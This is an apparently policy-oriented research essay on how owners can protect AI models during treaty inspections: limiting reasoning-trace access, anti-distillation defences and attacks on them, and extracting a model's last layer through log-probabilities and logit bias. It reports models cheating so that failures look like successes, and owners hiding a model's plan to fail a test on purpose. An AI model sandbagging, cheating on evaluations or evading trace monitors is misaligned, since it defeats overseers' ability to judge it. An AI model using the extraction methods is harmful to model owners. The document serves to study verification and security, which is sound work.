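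Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that training on reasoning written towards a known answer can seriously harm a strong student model. They had Qwen3-8B write two sets of traces for 935 mathematics problems, one after seeing only the problem and the other after also seeing the answer it had to reach. They kept only traces that ended correctly, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on each set. The copy trained on ordinary traces scored 95.1 per cent on MATH500, about the same as before training, and 71.7 per cent on AIME problems. The copy trained on traces written towards the answer scored 78.9 per cent on MATH500 and 44.4 per cent on AIME problems.

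The second set of traces often stated the answer near the beginning and then justified it, and the student learned to do the same. Most of the harm came from the instruction to argue towards the answer. When the model was given the answer with a more neutral instruction, the MATH500 score fell by only about one point. The result is therefore a warning against crude reconstruction, in which the copyist asks a model to explain a known answer. It applies less clearly to inversion models that have learned to imitate real reasoning.

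None of these experiments trains a large, capable student on both real and reconstructed traces from a leading closed model, which is the comparison an owner would most like to see. The s1 results do show that large students can learn a lot from a few real traces. Moonshot's alleged attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning suggest that a capable developer considers reconstructed traces worth some effort too.

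The harm to an owner from showing real traces probably depends most on how far its model is ahead of others. R1's traces were as useful as any the copyist could reconstruct from GPT-5.4 mini, because R1 was just as good at mathematics. No open model can supply comparable traces for a skill that only an unreleased model has, such as breaking into a hardened network. An inversion model trained on weaker reasoning may also be unable to fill in steps that no weaker model would have thought of. An owner can show an evaluator traces for ordinary school mathematics at little risk. For the dangerous skills that a treaty evaluator is most likely to test, it would be safer to assume that real traces are considerably more useful to a copyist than reconstructions, and to limit how many leave the building.

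### Showing only some of the reasoning

The evaluator doesn't need to read every trace. For a failed attempt, it mainly needs to know how the model approached the task and why it stopped making progress. Mythos Preview failed seven of its ten attempts at The Last Ones. Showing the evaluator the reasoning for the first ten and last ten steps of each failed attempt would cover 140 steps. At Fable's average of 2,900 written tokens per step, three quarters of them reasoning, those steps would contain about 305,000 tokens of reasoning, as much text as 50 of R1's traces. The reasoning in all ten full attempts could equal more than 1,100 R1 traces.

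The evaluator should choose which steps to read, and only after the test has finished. If the owner chose, it could leave out the incriminating steps. If either side chose in advance, the owner could arrange for the model to behave well in those steps alone.

An evaluator who read only failed attempts would miss the kind of cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, which could make failures look like successes. The evaluator would also need to read some successful attempts, which are the ones a rival would most like to keep. One complete attempt at The Last Ones would contain about as much reasoning as 110 of R1's traces. That is little training text, but it might show step by step how the model took over a network.

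Reasoning traces from failed attempts can also be useful to someone training a copy of the model. Nearly half the answers in the s1 training set were wrong, but the model trained on it still improved. Showing evaluators only a small sample of traces protects the owner mainly by limiting the amount of training data they could collect.

### Reading traces on the owner's premises

An owner could let the evaluator read more if the text never left the owner's control. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that other industries use for sensitive documents, including on-site review rooms, escorts and screening of visiting staff. An expert who read a successful attack there could remember the main idea and perhaps reuse it. But nobody could memorise a thousand traces of several thousand tokens each, so the evaluator would leave with almost no training data.

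Reasoning traces are difficult to review because there is so much to read. The reasoning in ten full attempts at The Last Ones might total 7 million to 30 million tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 350 to 1,500 hours to read it. Reading the reasoning from the narrower cyber tasks would take several times as long. Evaluators already use AI models for this kind of work, so they would want to bring one into the room.

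Choosing whose model reads the traces is delicate. In METR's monitoring experiment, OpenAI asked METR to use only OpenAI models to read the GPT-5 transcripts that included reasoning. This kept the traces away from competing companies, and METR could accept it because it had no particular reason to think the monitors were rigged. A treaty evaluator would have such a reason, but it could bring its own open model and run it on a computer with no outside connection, which the evaluated model's owner would keep or wipe afterwards. The open model would probably miss more than the best closed one, since METR found that more capable monitors caught more.

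The two sides would also have to agree on what the evaluator could report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR understood that OpenAI would review the account only for confidential information, and METR's conclusions did not change. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A foreign government could hardly rely on an inspection if its rival could suppress the findings.

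In METR's exercise earlier in 2026, the four companies had less power over the result. They could remove their own non-public information from the report but had no right to approve the report. Each could, however, withdraw quietly before approving any disclosure. METR has also reviewed unredacted internal documents from Anthropic to judge a report on sabotage risk. A treaty could build on these arrangements by letting inspectors read freely while fixing the form of their report in advance. The owner could then check that the report contained no quotations or technical methods but could not change the verdict.

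### Summaries and fixed questions

Giving the evaluator the summaries that customers see would be simpler but is probably a poor compromise. In METR's experiment, access to reasoning helped monitors much less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose traces were summaries, than with GPT-5, whose traces were complete. The summaries may not explain the difference, because monitors already caught Claude very often without them. Still, a treaty evaluator could not trust the owner's software to include a sentence in which the model decided to fail. Summaries can also help others distil the owner's model. In the experiment with R1 as the target, adding them raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 29.7 to 36.3 per cent.

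Answers to a fixed list of questions would expose less of the model's reasoning and might be more useful to the evaluator. For each attempt, the owner's software could report whether the model refused, whether it mentioned being tested, whether it considered failing on purpose and whether it looked for the test's answers. These few yes-or-no answers would be almost useless for training a rival model.

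The evaluator could check these answers by reading a random sample of the traces on the owner's premises. It could require a cryptographic fingerprint of each trace as soon as the model finished writing it, to prevent the owner from rewriting traces before the visit. The owner could still forge a trace before fingerprinting it, but would have to do so without knowing which traces the evaluator would read. If the evaluator found a false answer in the sample, the agreement could allow it to read the rest.

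## Altering a model's outputs so that they teach less

An owner that lets an evaluator keep some of a model's text can try to alter that text so that it harms a student model trained on it but remains useful to human readers. Researchers call this an anti-distillation defence. American agencies have advised companies to treat suspected distillers this way, and some companies already do something similar. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) cites leaked source code showing that Anthropic's service silently added invented tool descriptions to the model's instructions in some Claude Code sessions.

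Altering a model's outputs to make them less useful for training could also change the result of a treaty evaluator's test.

### Choosing words that harm a student

Antidistillation sampling alters the text while the model is writing it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, assume that the owner doesn't know which student a copyist will train, so the owner uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, or proxy. It makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that token would tend to make the proxy worse too. The method makes the teacher choose such tokens more often, by giving each token a new score:

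score_i = (log p_i) / τ + λ (log q′_i − log q_i) / ε

Here p_i is the teacher's probability for token i, q_i and q′_i are the original and worsened proxies' probabilities for that token, and ε is the size of the shift in weights. The parameter τ sets how random the teacher's choices are, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The softmax turns the scores into new probabilities.

In the kettle example, suppose τ is 1, λ is 0.5, and the proxy term is −1 for "hot", 0 for "full" and 2 for "broken". The teacher's probabilities change from 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent to about 55, 33 and 12 per cent. Every user, including a copyist, now gets "broken" more than three times as often.

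Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1 as the teacher, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model of the same size as the proxy as the student. The teacher could still solve 70 per cent of problems while producing text that left the student worse than before training. Making the teacher's word choices more random harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Libon and colleagues reported that performance fell by roughly 40 per cent for the student and 20 per cent for the teacher.

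Altering outputs this way lowers their quality as well as their accuracy. In one published example, the teacher's solution to a problem about a painter's sales starts by repeating the word "fiber" and declining to help, then gives the right answer. The defence is also slow. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of about 2.9 times the teacher's running time for the leading existing defence, and 1.6 times for its own faster design.

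A copyist can recover much of the loss by cleaning the data. Libon and colleagues found that deleting repetitive passages made training on the altered text worthwhile again at every strength of alteration that left the teacher at least 70 per cent accurate. When they also doubled the number of queries and asked again where an answer was wrong, the student recovered almost fully at the three weakest of the five strengths. Allouah and colleagues gave more weight to the traces that helped the student most, which raised its accuracy by roughly 50 per cent compared with ordinary training on the same text. A treaty could limit repeated queries, but it could not stop the evaluator's government from cleaning text it already had.

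### Rewriting finished reasoning

The owner can instead edit the model's reasoning after the model finishes. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called PART, which makes two changes to the reasoning and leaves the final answer unchanged.

PART removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words carry little information for a reader, but they affect training strongly because students give them low probabilities. The squared size of the correction at one position is Σ_i s_i² + 1 − 2s_y, where s_i is the student's probability for token i and s_y is its probability for the token in the teacher's text. If a student gives "hot", "full" and "broken" probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the squared size is 0.24 when the teacher's text has "hot" and 1.04 when it has "broken".

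The other change moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that support it. People often read mathematics in this order, with a lemma before its proof, but a language model that writes this way has to produce the conclusion before working it out. Lee and colleagues' student model had a similar problem after training on reasoning that stated its answer early.

Ding and colleagues tested PART on five Qwen students with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, using 17,000 examples. Their average scores on four tests of mathematics, programming and science were 6 to 11 percentage points lower than after training on the original traces. On AIME, the 14-billion-weight student fell from 43.8 to 25.8 per cent and the 32-billion-weight student from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent. The larger student still learned a great deal, since a closely related model of that size scored only 26.7 per cent without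 such training.

PART has little effect on users. A small model edits the traces, which adds about 4 per cent to the computation, and most participants in a survey with 31 responses found the edited traces about as informative as the originals.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use another language model to rewrite the whole trace. In one version, they instruct the rewriter to make the text less useful for training. In a stronger version, they search for a better instruction. A model proposes several, the researchers train proxy students on the text each one produces, and the model uses the results to propose more.

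They tested three students with between 1 billion and 3 billion weights. The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, to below 20 per cent on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. The teacher's measured accuracy rose by about 3 per cent on GSM8K and 22 per cent on MATH because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. But the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was far larger than the 7-billion-weight teacher. An owner protecting the best model would have no stronger model to do the rewriting. Allouah and colleagues also found that rewriting can noticeably lower the quality of the reasoning.

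Simple paraphrasing software increased the damage in Ma and colleagues' tests, but a capable language model may help the copyist. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, designed a defence that adds false starts, digressions or jargon to a model's reasoning. They asked an open model with 14 billion weights to restate the altered text plainly, without telling it what the defence had done. Student models could again learn easily from the restated text.

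### After reinforcement learning

Most tests of these defences measure the student right after it trains on the teacher's text. In September 2026, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argued in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that someone serious about copying a model would then train the student further with reinforcement learning.

They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths to a Qwen teacher with 1.5 billion weights. The teacher lost 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its accuracy. They trained a Qwen student with 0.5 billion weights on each set of the teacher's text, then gave every version the same reinforcement learning. The averages below cover GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, another mathematics test about as hard as MATH500.

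| Text the student trained on | Average before reinforcement learning (%) | Average after (%) | Minerva after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 36.9 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| Lightly altered | 34.9 | 40.8 | 39.3 |
| Moderately altered | 30.7 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| Heavily altered | 13.1 | 34.3 | 31.4 |

Moderate alteration lowered the student's score by 7.3 points before reinforcement learning, but the difference disappeared afterwards. Only heavy alteration did the student lasting harm, and it also cut the accuracy of the owner's model by 86 per cent, which would make that model impossible to sell.

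The averages are weaker evidence than they look, however, because the student that had never seen the teacher's text also reached 40.3 per cent. Distillation had added almost nothing by the end for a defence to remove. The Minerva results are more informative. Training on unaltered text raised the score after reinforcement learning by 2.5 points, and training on lightly or moderately altered text raised it by nearly as much.

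Further training with reinforcement learning can undo the damage done by distilling from altered text. Distillation trains a student to give some probability to everything its teacher might write, so the student picks up new kinds of errors along with new ways of solving problems. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, distillation increased the share of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning did more for accuracy on a single attempt, by concentrating probability on solutions that worked. It makes bad habits learned from altered text less likely if they lead to wrong answers.

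This works as long as the student sometimes succeeds. Suppose it writes 16 answers to each question, as in DeepSeek's training of R1. A student that is right 20 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. If a defence halves its success rate to 10 per cent, the chance is still 81 per cent. If the success rate falls to 1 per cent, the chance is only 15 per cent. When all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same score, so the student learns nothing from them. That may partly explain why heavy alteration did lasting harm.

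A second experiment had the opposite result. With a Llama student of 3 billion weights and a larger Qwen teacher, the student averaged 27.9 per cent after reinforcement learning when distilled on unaltered text, 22.3 on lightly altered text and 21.4 on moderately altered text. A student with no distillation reached 24.3, more than either student given altered text. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the altered text may have worked because it came from a worse teacher, since the teacher lost 10 per cent of its accuracy even at the light setting. Their title therefore overstates their findings on antidistillation sampling, which failed with one small student and worked with another.

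They did not test PART or Ma and colleagues' rewriting method. PART seems vulnerable to reinforcement learning, which would reward a student for checking its work wherever checking led to more correct answers. An owner facing a rival state should in any case expect it to use reinforcement learning, because the state's leading developers already do so on a large scale.

Javaheri and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that block a whole subject. Anthropic's safeguards against cybersecurity questions reportedly frustrated one attempt to distil Claude Fable 5. Such a block is little help to a model's owner when the evaluator is testing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

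### Whether the scores can stay the same

Antidistillation sampling cannot be relied on to preserve a model's score, because it changes the words the model produces. In an agent test those words include commands, and small losses in reliability compound over a long task. A model that completes each step of a 32-step attack with probability 0.99 finishes the attack 72 per cent of the time, but this falls to 38 per cent if altered outputs lower the probability to 0.97 per step.

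Rewriting can inflate a score. When Ma and colleagues' rewriter corrected the teacher's mistakes, the resulting accuracy reflected both models, so an evaluator would learn little from it about what the teacher could do alone.

A defence that edits only finished reasoning can leave scores unchanged. PART keeps the final answer, and in an agent test the owner could run the model's original commands and edit only the record that the evaluator receives. But evaluators also read the record to find out whether a model refused, cheated or failed on purpose. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that keeps the answer and deletes the sentences that most influence later reasoning, starting with those that express doubt, state plans or check earlier work. This defence could therefore delete a model's plan to fail a test, which is evidence an evaluator needs.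 PART deletes less, but Ding and colleagues asked readers how informative its traces were, not whether they could still spot deception in them.

If owners were allowed to alter outputs, a dishonest owner could also blame the defence for odd behaviour or a surprisingly low score that an evaluator noticed.

### Checking for distortion

Some alterations are easy to notice. In Ding and colleagues' data, self-talk words made up 2.9 per cent of the original traces and 0.4 per cent after PART, so a word count could usually tell the two apart. *DistillGuard* (2026) suggests sending the same query repeatedly and comparing the responses. But Hartman and colleagues designed their defence to be hard to detect. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defence switches between styles from one request to the next, and acts only on users the owner has flagged. An evaluator could compare the answers it gets with those an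 ordinary customer gets, but not if the model is unreleased.

The evaluator could ask for the same test with the defence on and off. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 50 to 45 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would need about 1,600 attempts under each condition. That is feasible for short questions but not for simulated cyberattacks, where ten attempts could easily miss a much larger drop. If the evaluator could trust the run with the defence off, it could use that score alone.

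A safer approach would be to score the unaltered outputs first and alter only the copies that leave the owner's premises. The evaluator could compare a random sample of the altered copies with fingerprinted originals on the premises. If the owner had removed important evidence from 5 per cent of a large set, a sample of 59 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case. For a test with only ten attempts, the evaluator would need to read all ten originals.

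## Recovering part of OpenAI's models from probability outputs

At AL2, the middle level of access that Charnock and colleagues define, an evaluator receives log-probabilities as well as text, and can use them to work out some of the model's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models through the company's public API for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). Researchers had extracted small networks before, but nobody had recovered precise parameters from a language model in commercial use.

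### The last step of the calculation

Before it computes any logits, a language model turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, its hidden state. The number h is the model's width. The last step, from the hidden state to the logits, is a matrix multiplication:

logits = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden state, and W is a matrix with one row for each token and h columns. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the hidden state and adds up the results. All the complicated parts of the model are inside g.

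A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so it computes 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the 4,096 columns of W, so all the lists the model can produce lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions.

In a toy example, a model with a width of 2 and five tokens has hidden states of (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 3) for prompts A, B and C.

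| Token | W, column 1 | W, column 2 | Logit for A | Logit for B | Logit for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The logits for C are twice those for A minus those for B. Suppose a copyist has the full lists for A and B but only the first two logits for C. The copyist can solve 3a + b = 5 and 3a − b = 7 to get a = 2 and b = −1, then calculate the other three logits without asking for them.

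To find the width of a real model, the copyist puts many lists of logits side by side in a matrix and calculates its singular values. Each singular value measures how far the lists extend in one of several perpendicular directions. The singular values for the three lists in the table are about 10.3, 3.0 and 0, so the lists occupy two dimensions. In a real model, rounding errors make the extra values tiny rather than zero, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next.

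With Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop became visible after slightly more than 2,048 lists. The estimate was within one of the true width for five of the six open models tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was estimated at 757 because it barely uses the other 11 directions.

### The part that stays unknown

The same lists also reveal W multiplied by an unknown matrix G. In the toy model, the copyist can use the logits for A and B as the two columns of a substitute for W. This substitute equals W · G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden states for A and B. The copyist never sees the hidden states, so it doesn't know G. For a model of width h, the copyist also gets W · G, but G is h × h.

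More queries cannot remove this uncertainty completely, because doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden state would leave every logit unchanged. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for the common transformer designs, nobody can recover W exactly from logits alone. In LLaMA 7B, W contains about 131 million numbers and G about 16.8 million, so the logits determine most of W but leave about 16.8 million quantities undetermined.

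Log-probabilities add another ambiguity because they equal the logits minus an unknown constant that differs from prompt to prompt. The copyist removes this constant by subtracting the average of each list from its entries. It then recovers W · G up to one unknown row of numbers, which could be added to every token's row without changing any probability.

### Results from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before they attacked five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, but asked them not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo.

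| Model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (not attempted) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

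The researchers recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage. After choosing the best possible G, they found typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 in the recovered numbers. For comparison, randomly chosen weights differed from the true ones by about 0.02 in their tests on open models. They deleted the data afterwards. For the other three models, they recovered only the width, to keep the weights secure.

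### Getting logits from a service that hides them

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not the full list of logits. But users could also add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens, using a setting called logit bias. Developers use this setting to make a model more or less likely to use certain words.

Together, the two features exposed every logit. In the earlier example, the model continued "The kettle is" with "hot", "full" or "broken", whose logits were 3, 2 and 0. Suppose the API shows only the top two tokens. A user who adds 10 to the logit for "broken" will see "broken" and "hot", with log-probabilities that differ by 7. Subtracting the 10 shows that the original logit for "broken" is 3 below the one for "hot". If the API shows five tokens, the user can raise four at a time into view and keep the token that is normally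 most likely as a reference point.

This takes a quarter of a query per logit, or 25,000 queries for one full list from a vocabulary of 100,000. Collecting 4,100 full lists would take about 100 million. Finding only the model's width takes fewer queries, because the copyist needs logits for only slightly more tokens than that width, not for the whole vocabulary.

According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its service after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

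After the fix, the attack needed more queries but was still possible. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already described a way to recover probabilities from a service that shows only the chosen token. The user raises the bias on "broken" until the model chooses it instead of "hot", and the bias at which this happens is the difference between their logits. Carlini and colleagues improved the method by changing the biases of many tokens at once. This reduced the number of queries to 3.7 per logit, which is still about 15 times as many as before the fix.

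Removing logit bias would stop these attacks, but customers have legitimate uses for it. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses. Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered layer less accurate, but also makes the outputs less useful. Storing the weights less precisely doesn't help, since the researchers found the width of LLaMA 7B just as easily when its weights had only 4 bits each.

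A model's owner can also fake its width. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random numbers too small to affect the model's answers much, which made it appear to be 1,024 wide instead of 768.

### What the width gives away

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 full lists of probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the estimate up. The preference for powers of two is fairly weak evidence, since OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536.

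A model's width gives only a rough idea of its size, because size also depends on the number of layers, which can't be worked out from the width. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion weights, so Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. Its total could be much larger, because some models contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few at a time.

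Researchers have inferred other design details from the same kind of output. Carlini and colleagues could tell which of two common methods a model used to rescale its hidden state. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only one query to find how precisely a model stores its logits. They searched for a constant that, when added to all 20 log-probabilities, gave numbers that a particular format can represent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32 bits per logit, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

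A rival developer might find such facts mildly useful for estimating what a competitor's model costs to run. But they would save the rival little work, because developers of open models publish the same details about their own designs.

An honest evaluator could use the leak to check which model it is testing. Each model's logits occupy a different space, which changes when the developer retrains the last layer. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the space does not, the developer has probably altered the model's hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. Finlayson and colleagues regard this check as a reason to keep log-probabilities available. A treaty evaluator could use it to find out whether the owner had swapped in a weaker model partway through the test.

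Anyone who has collected enough of the tested model's logits can forge outputs that lie in the right space, so the owner could defeat this simple check. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a stricter one. Just before the last layer, nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, and each model has its own ellipse. In tests on open models, outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them than to any other model's. Such outputs are hard for outsiders to forge because they would first have to work out the ellipse.

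But the model's owner knows the ellipse and could move a weaker model's outputs onto it, so the check would work better against a third party that falsely attributed an output to the owner's model than against the owner.

### An evaluator who receives full logits

A treaty evaluator at AL3 would receive logits directly, so it would not need to work them out using logit bias. It could recover the last layer of a model with a width of 4,096 from about 4,100 lists of logits, whereas Carlini and colleagues allowed for up to 400 million queries to recover gpt-3.5-turbo's last layer through the API. Full log-probabilities at AL2 would work almost as well.

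The attack may need fewer than 4,100 queries. The model computes a new list of logits for every token it generates, so an answer of 4,100 tokens, which is shorter than R1's average reasoning trace, produces 4,100 lists. One long answer with full logits could therefore be enough, or a few answers if the hidden states in a single text are too similar. A query cap strict enough to prevent this would also prevent any useful test.

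The owner can instead limit which log-probabilities evaluators receive. Evaluators want them mainly because they make measurements less noisy, as in the kettle example, where one query replaced hundreds. That rarely requires log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. For a multiple-choice question, an evaluator needs only the probabilities of the four options, and for a test of refusals, it might need those of a few dozen words that refusals tend to start with.

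If the owner releases only 100 values per prompt, the copyist cannot recover W by this method, no matter how many prompts it sends. Each new prompt adds 100 measurements but also a new hidden state with 4,096 unknown numbers. The limit has to apply to each prompt, not just each query, or the copyist could send the same prompt repeatedly and ask about different tokens each time. The limit should also be the same for every model, because one calculated from the width would reveal the width.

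Carlini and colleagues considered a limit of this kind for commercial services but saw two problems. Customers could evade it with multiple accounts, and the company would have to track everyone's queries, which raises privacy concerns. Neither problem matters much under a treaty, because the evaluator has one known account and the owner records its queries anyway.

A small set of values can still reveal information unrelated to W. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, better than chance, details of an input that the user had not asked the model about. An evaluator usually wrote the input, so it learns nothing from this except about any standing instructions the owner has added, and at AL1 it already receives those.

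### How much a rival would gain

The last layer of LLaMA 7B has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 2 per cent of the model. The share can be smaller in larger models. LLaMA 65B has the same vocabulary and a width of 8,192, so its last layer contains about 0.4 per cent of its weights. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary four times as large, which raises the share to 1.5 per cent.

A model can't be run with only its last layer, which turns the final hidden state into scores for words. The earlier layers produce that hidden state. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. They also saw no obvious way to extend the method to the layer before it, because the method depends on a purely linear step and the earlier layers contain nonlinear operations.

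The recovered layer may be most useful for collecting training data from a public API. Once a copyist knows the space the logits lie in, it needs only about as many logits per prompt as the model is wide and can calculate the rest, as with prompt C in the toy model. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this makes each full list about 24 times cheaper to collect. The saving could help with distillation, because full lists of probabilities are richer training data than text. An evaluator that already receives full lists has this data without the shortcut. For the owner, the value of full logits as training data is a better reason to withhold them than the loss of W.

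### Later work on the last layer

In principle, a copyist can use a model's ellipse to learn more about W. Carlini and colleagues showed that fitting an ellipse to the outputs would reduce the unknown matrix G to a rotation, which leaves about half as many unknown numbers. But determining an ellipse requires many more points than determining a flat space. In h dimensions it requires h(h + 3)/2 points, which is 5 for the toy model and about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096.

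Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that collecting enough outputs through an API like OpenAI's would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a model the size of Llama 3 70B at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. They reported that OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider that still gave customers log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

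These prices would not protect an owner that handed over full logits during a treaty evaluation. The attack on the largest model in the estimate needs about 33.6 million lists of logits. The cyber tests described earlier might produce 52 million to 222 million tokens, each with its own list.

The calculation is a much bigger obstacle. Its running time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width makes it take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues fitted ellipses with up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors. They extrapolated that the calculation would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion weights, though they warned against taking the figure too literally. A state could use far more processors, but it would only get a slightly better copy of one layer.

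In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (October 2026) used the way computers round numbers to recover the constant that log-probabilities leave out. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two, so a sum just above 32 is rounded more coarsely than one just below it. A model with logits of 30 and 28 for two tokens assigns them exactly the same probabilities as a model with logits of 29.875 and 27.875. But if a user adds 2 to the first logit and a tiny amount more than 4 to the second, rounding can produce a tie in the first model and a win for the second token in the other. The user can work out the original logits by watching which token wins under carefully chosen biases.

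Chen and Gong used this to recover the complete last layer (512 rows by 64 columns) of a tiny story-writing model, up to the usual unknown matrix, only from its choice of tokens. They used about 14,300 token choices for each of at least 96 prompts. They also recovered individual logits from larger open models running on three widely used server programs, but did not test commercial services.

The missing constant never affects what a model writes, so a rival gains little from knowing it. The result matters more because it shows that hiding all probabilities does not make logit bias safe. A simple proposed fix is for the server to subtract the largest logit from all the others before it adds the user's biases, which removes the difference between the two models in the example. An evaluator seldom needs logit bias if it receives the probabilities it asks for, so a treaty could also leave the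 setting out.

### Attempts to copy the rest

Other researchers have looked for patterns that involve the whole model. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) extends the idea behind the toy example from single words to longer passages. It considers a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible continuation. In the models studied, weighted sums of a limited set of rows approximated the other rows. Someone who knows how a model continues certain texts can therefore partly predict how it will continue unrelated ones.

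Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that if this approximation is good enough, an algorithm can build a close copy of a model's behaviour from a manageable number of logit queries. They tried a simplified version on a story-writing model with 8 million weights, and the copy produced readable but strange sentences.

Real models do not yet fit the theorem's assumptions. Golowich and colleagues measured an open model with a billion weights and found that the error fell roughly in proportion to the number of rows raised to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rows. The proof requires the error to fall much faster, so for now ordinary distillation is the practical way to copy a model's behaviour.

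Work on recovering the weights of inner layers has succeeded only under artificial conditions. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover a single unit of attention, the operation with which a model combines information from different tokens. This takes about d² queries for a unit of width d, but the copyist must be able to input arbitrary numbers, and a language model's users can send only tokens. Real models also run many attention units in parallel, and the researchers proved that different weights can then give identical outputs for every input.

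### Access to the inner layers

An evaluator at AL3 might not face these restrictions, because it may be able to read or change the numbers inside the model. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) gives an idea of what such an evaluator could do. Hasan and Vassilev studied the feed-forward block, a two-layer network in every layer of a transformer that holds a large share of the transformer's weights. They assumed the copyist could send any input to one block and read its exact output.

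They recovered the directions of the weights in the block's first layer by measuring how the output curved as they changed the input slightly. This took 8,193 queries on small image classifiers with a width of 64. The recovered directions had an average similarity to the true ones of more than 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. They then trained the rest of a replacement block. With the replacement, the classifier gave the same answer as it did with the original block more than 92 per cent of the time.

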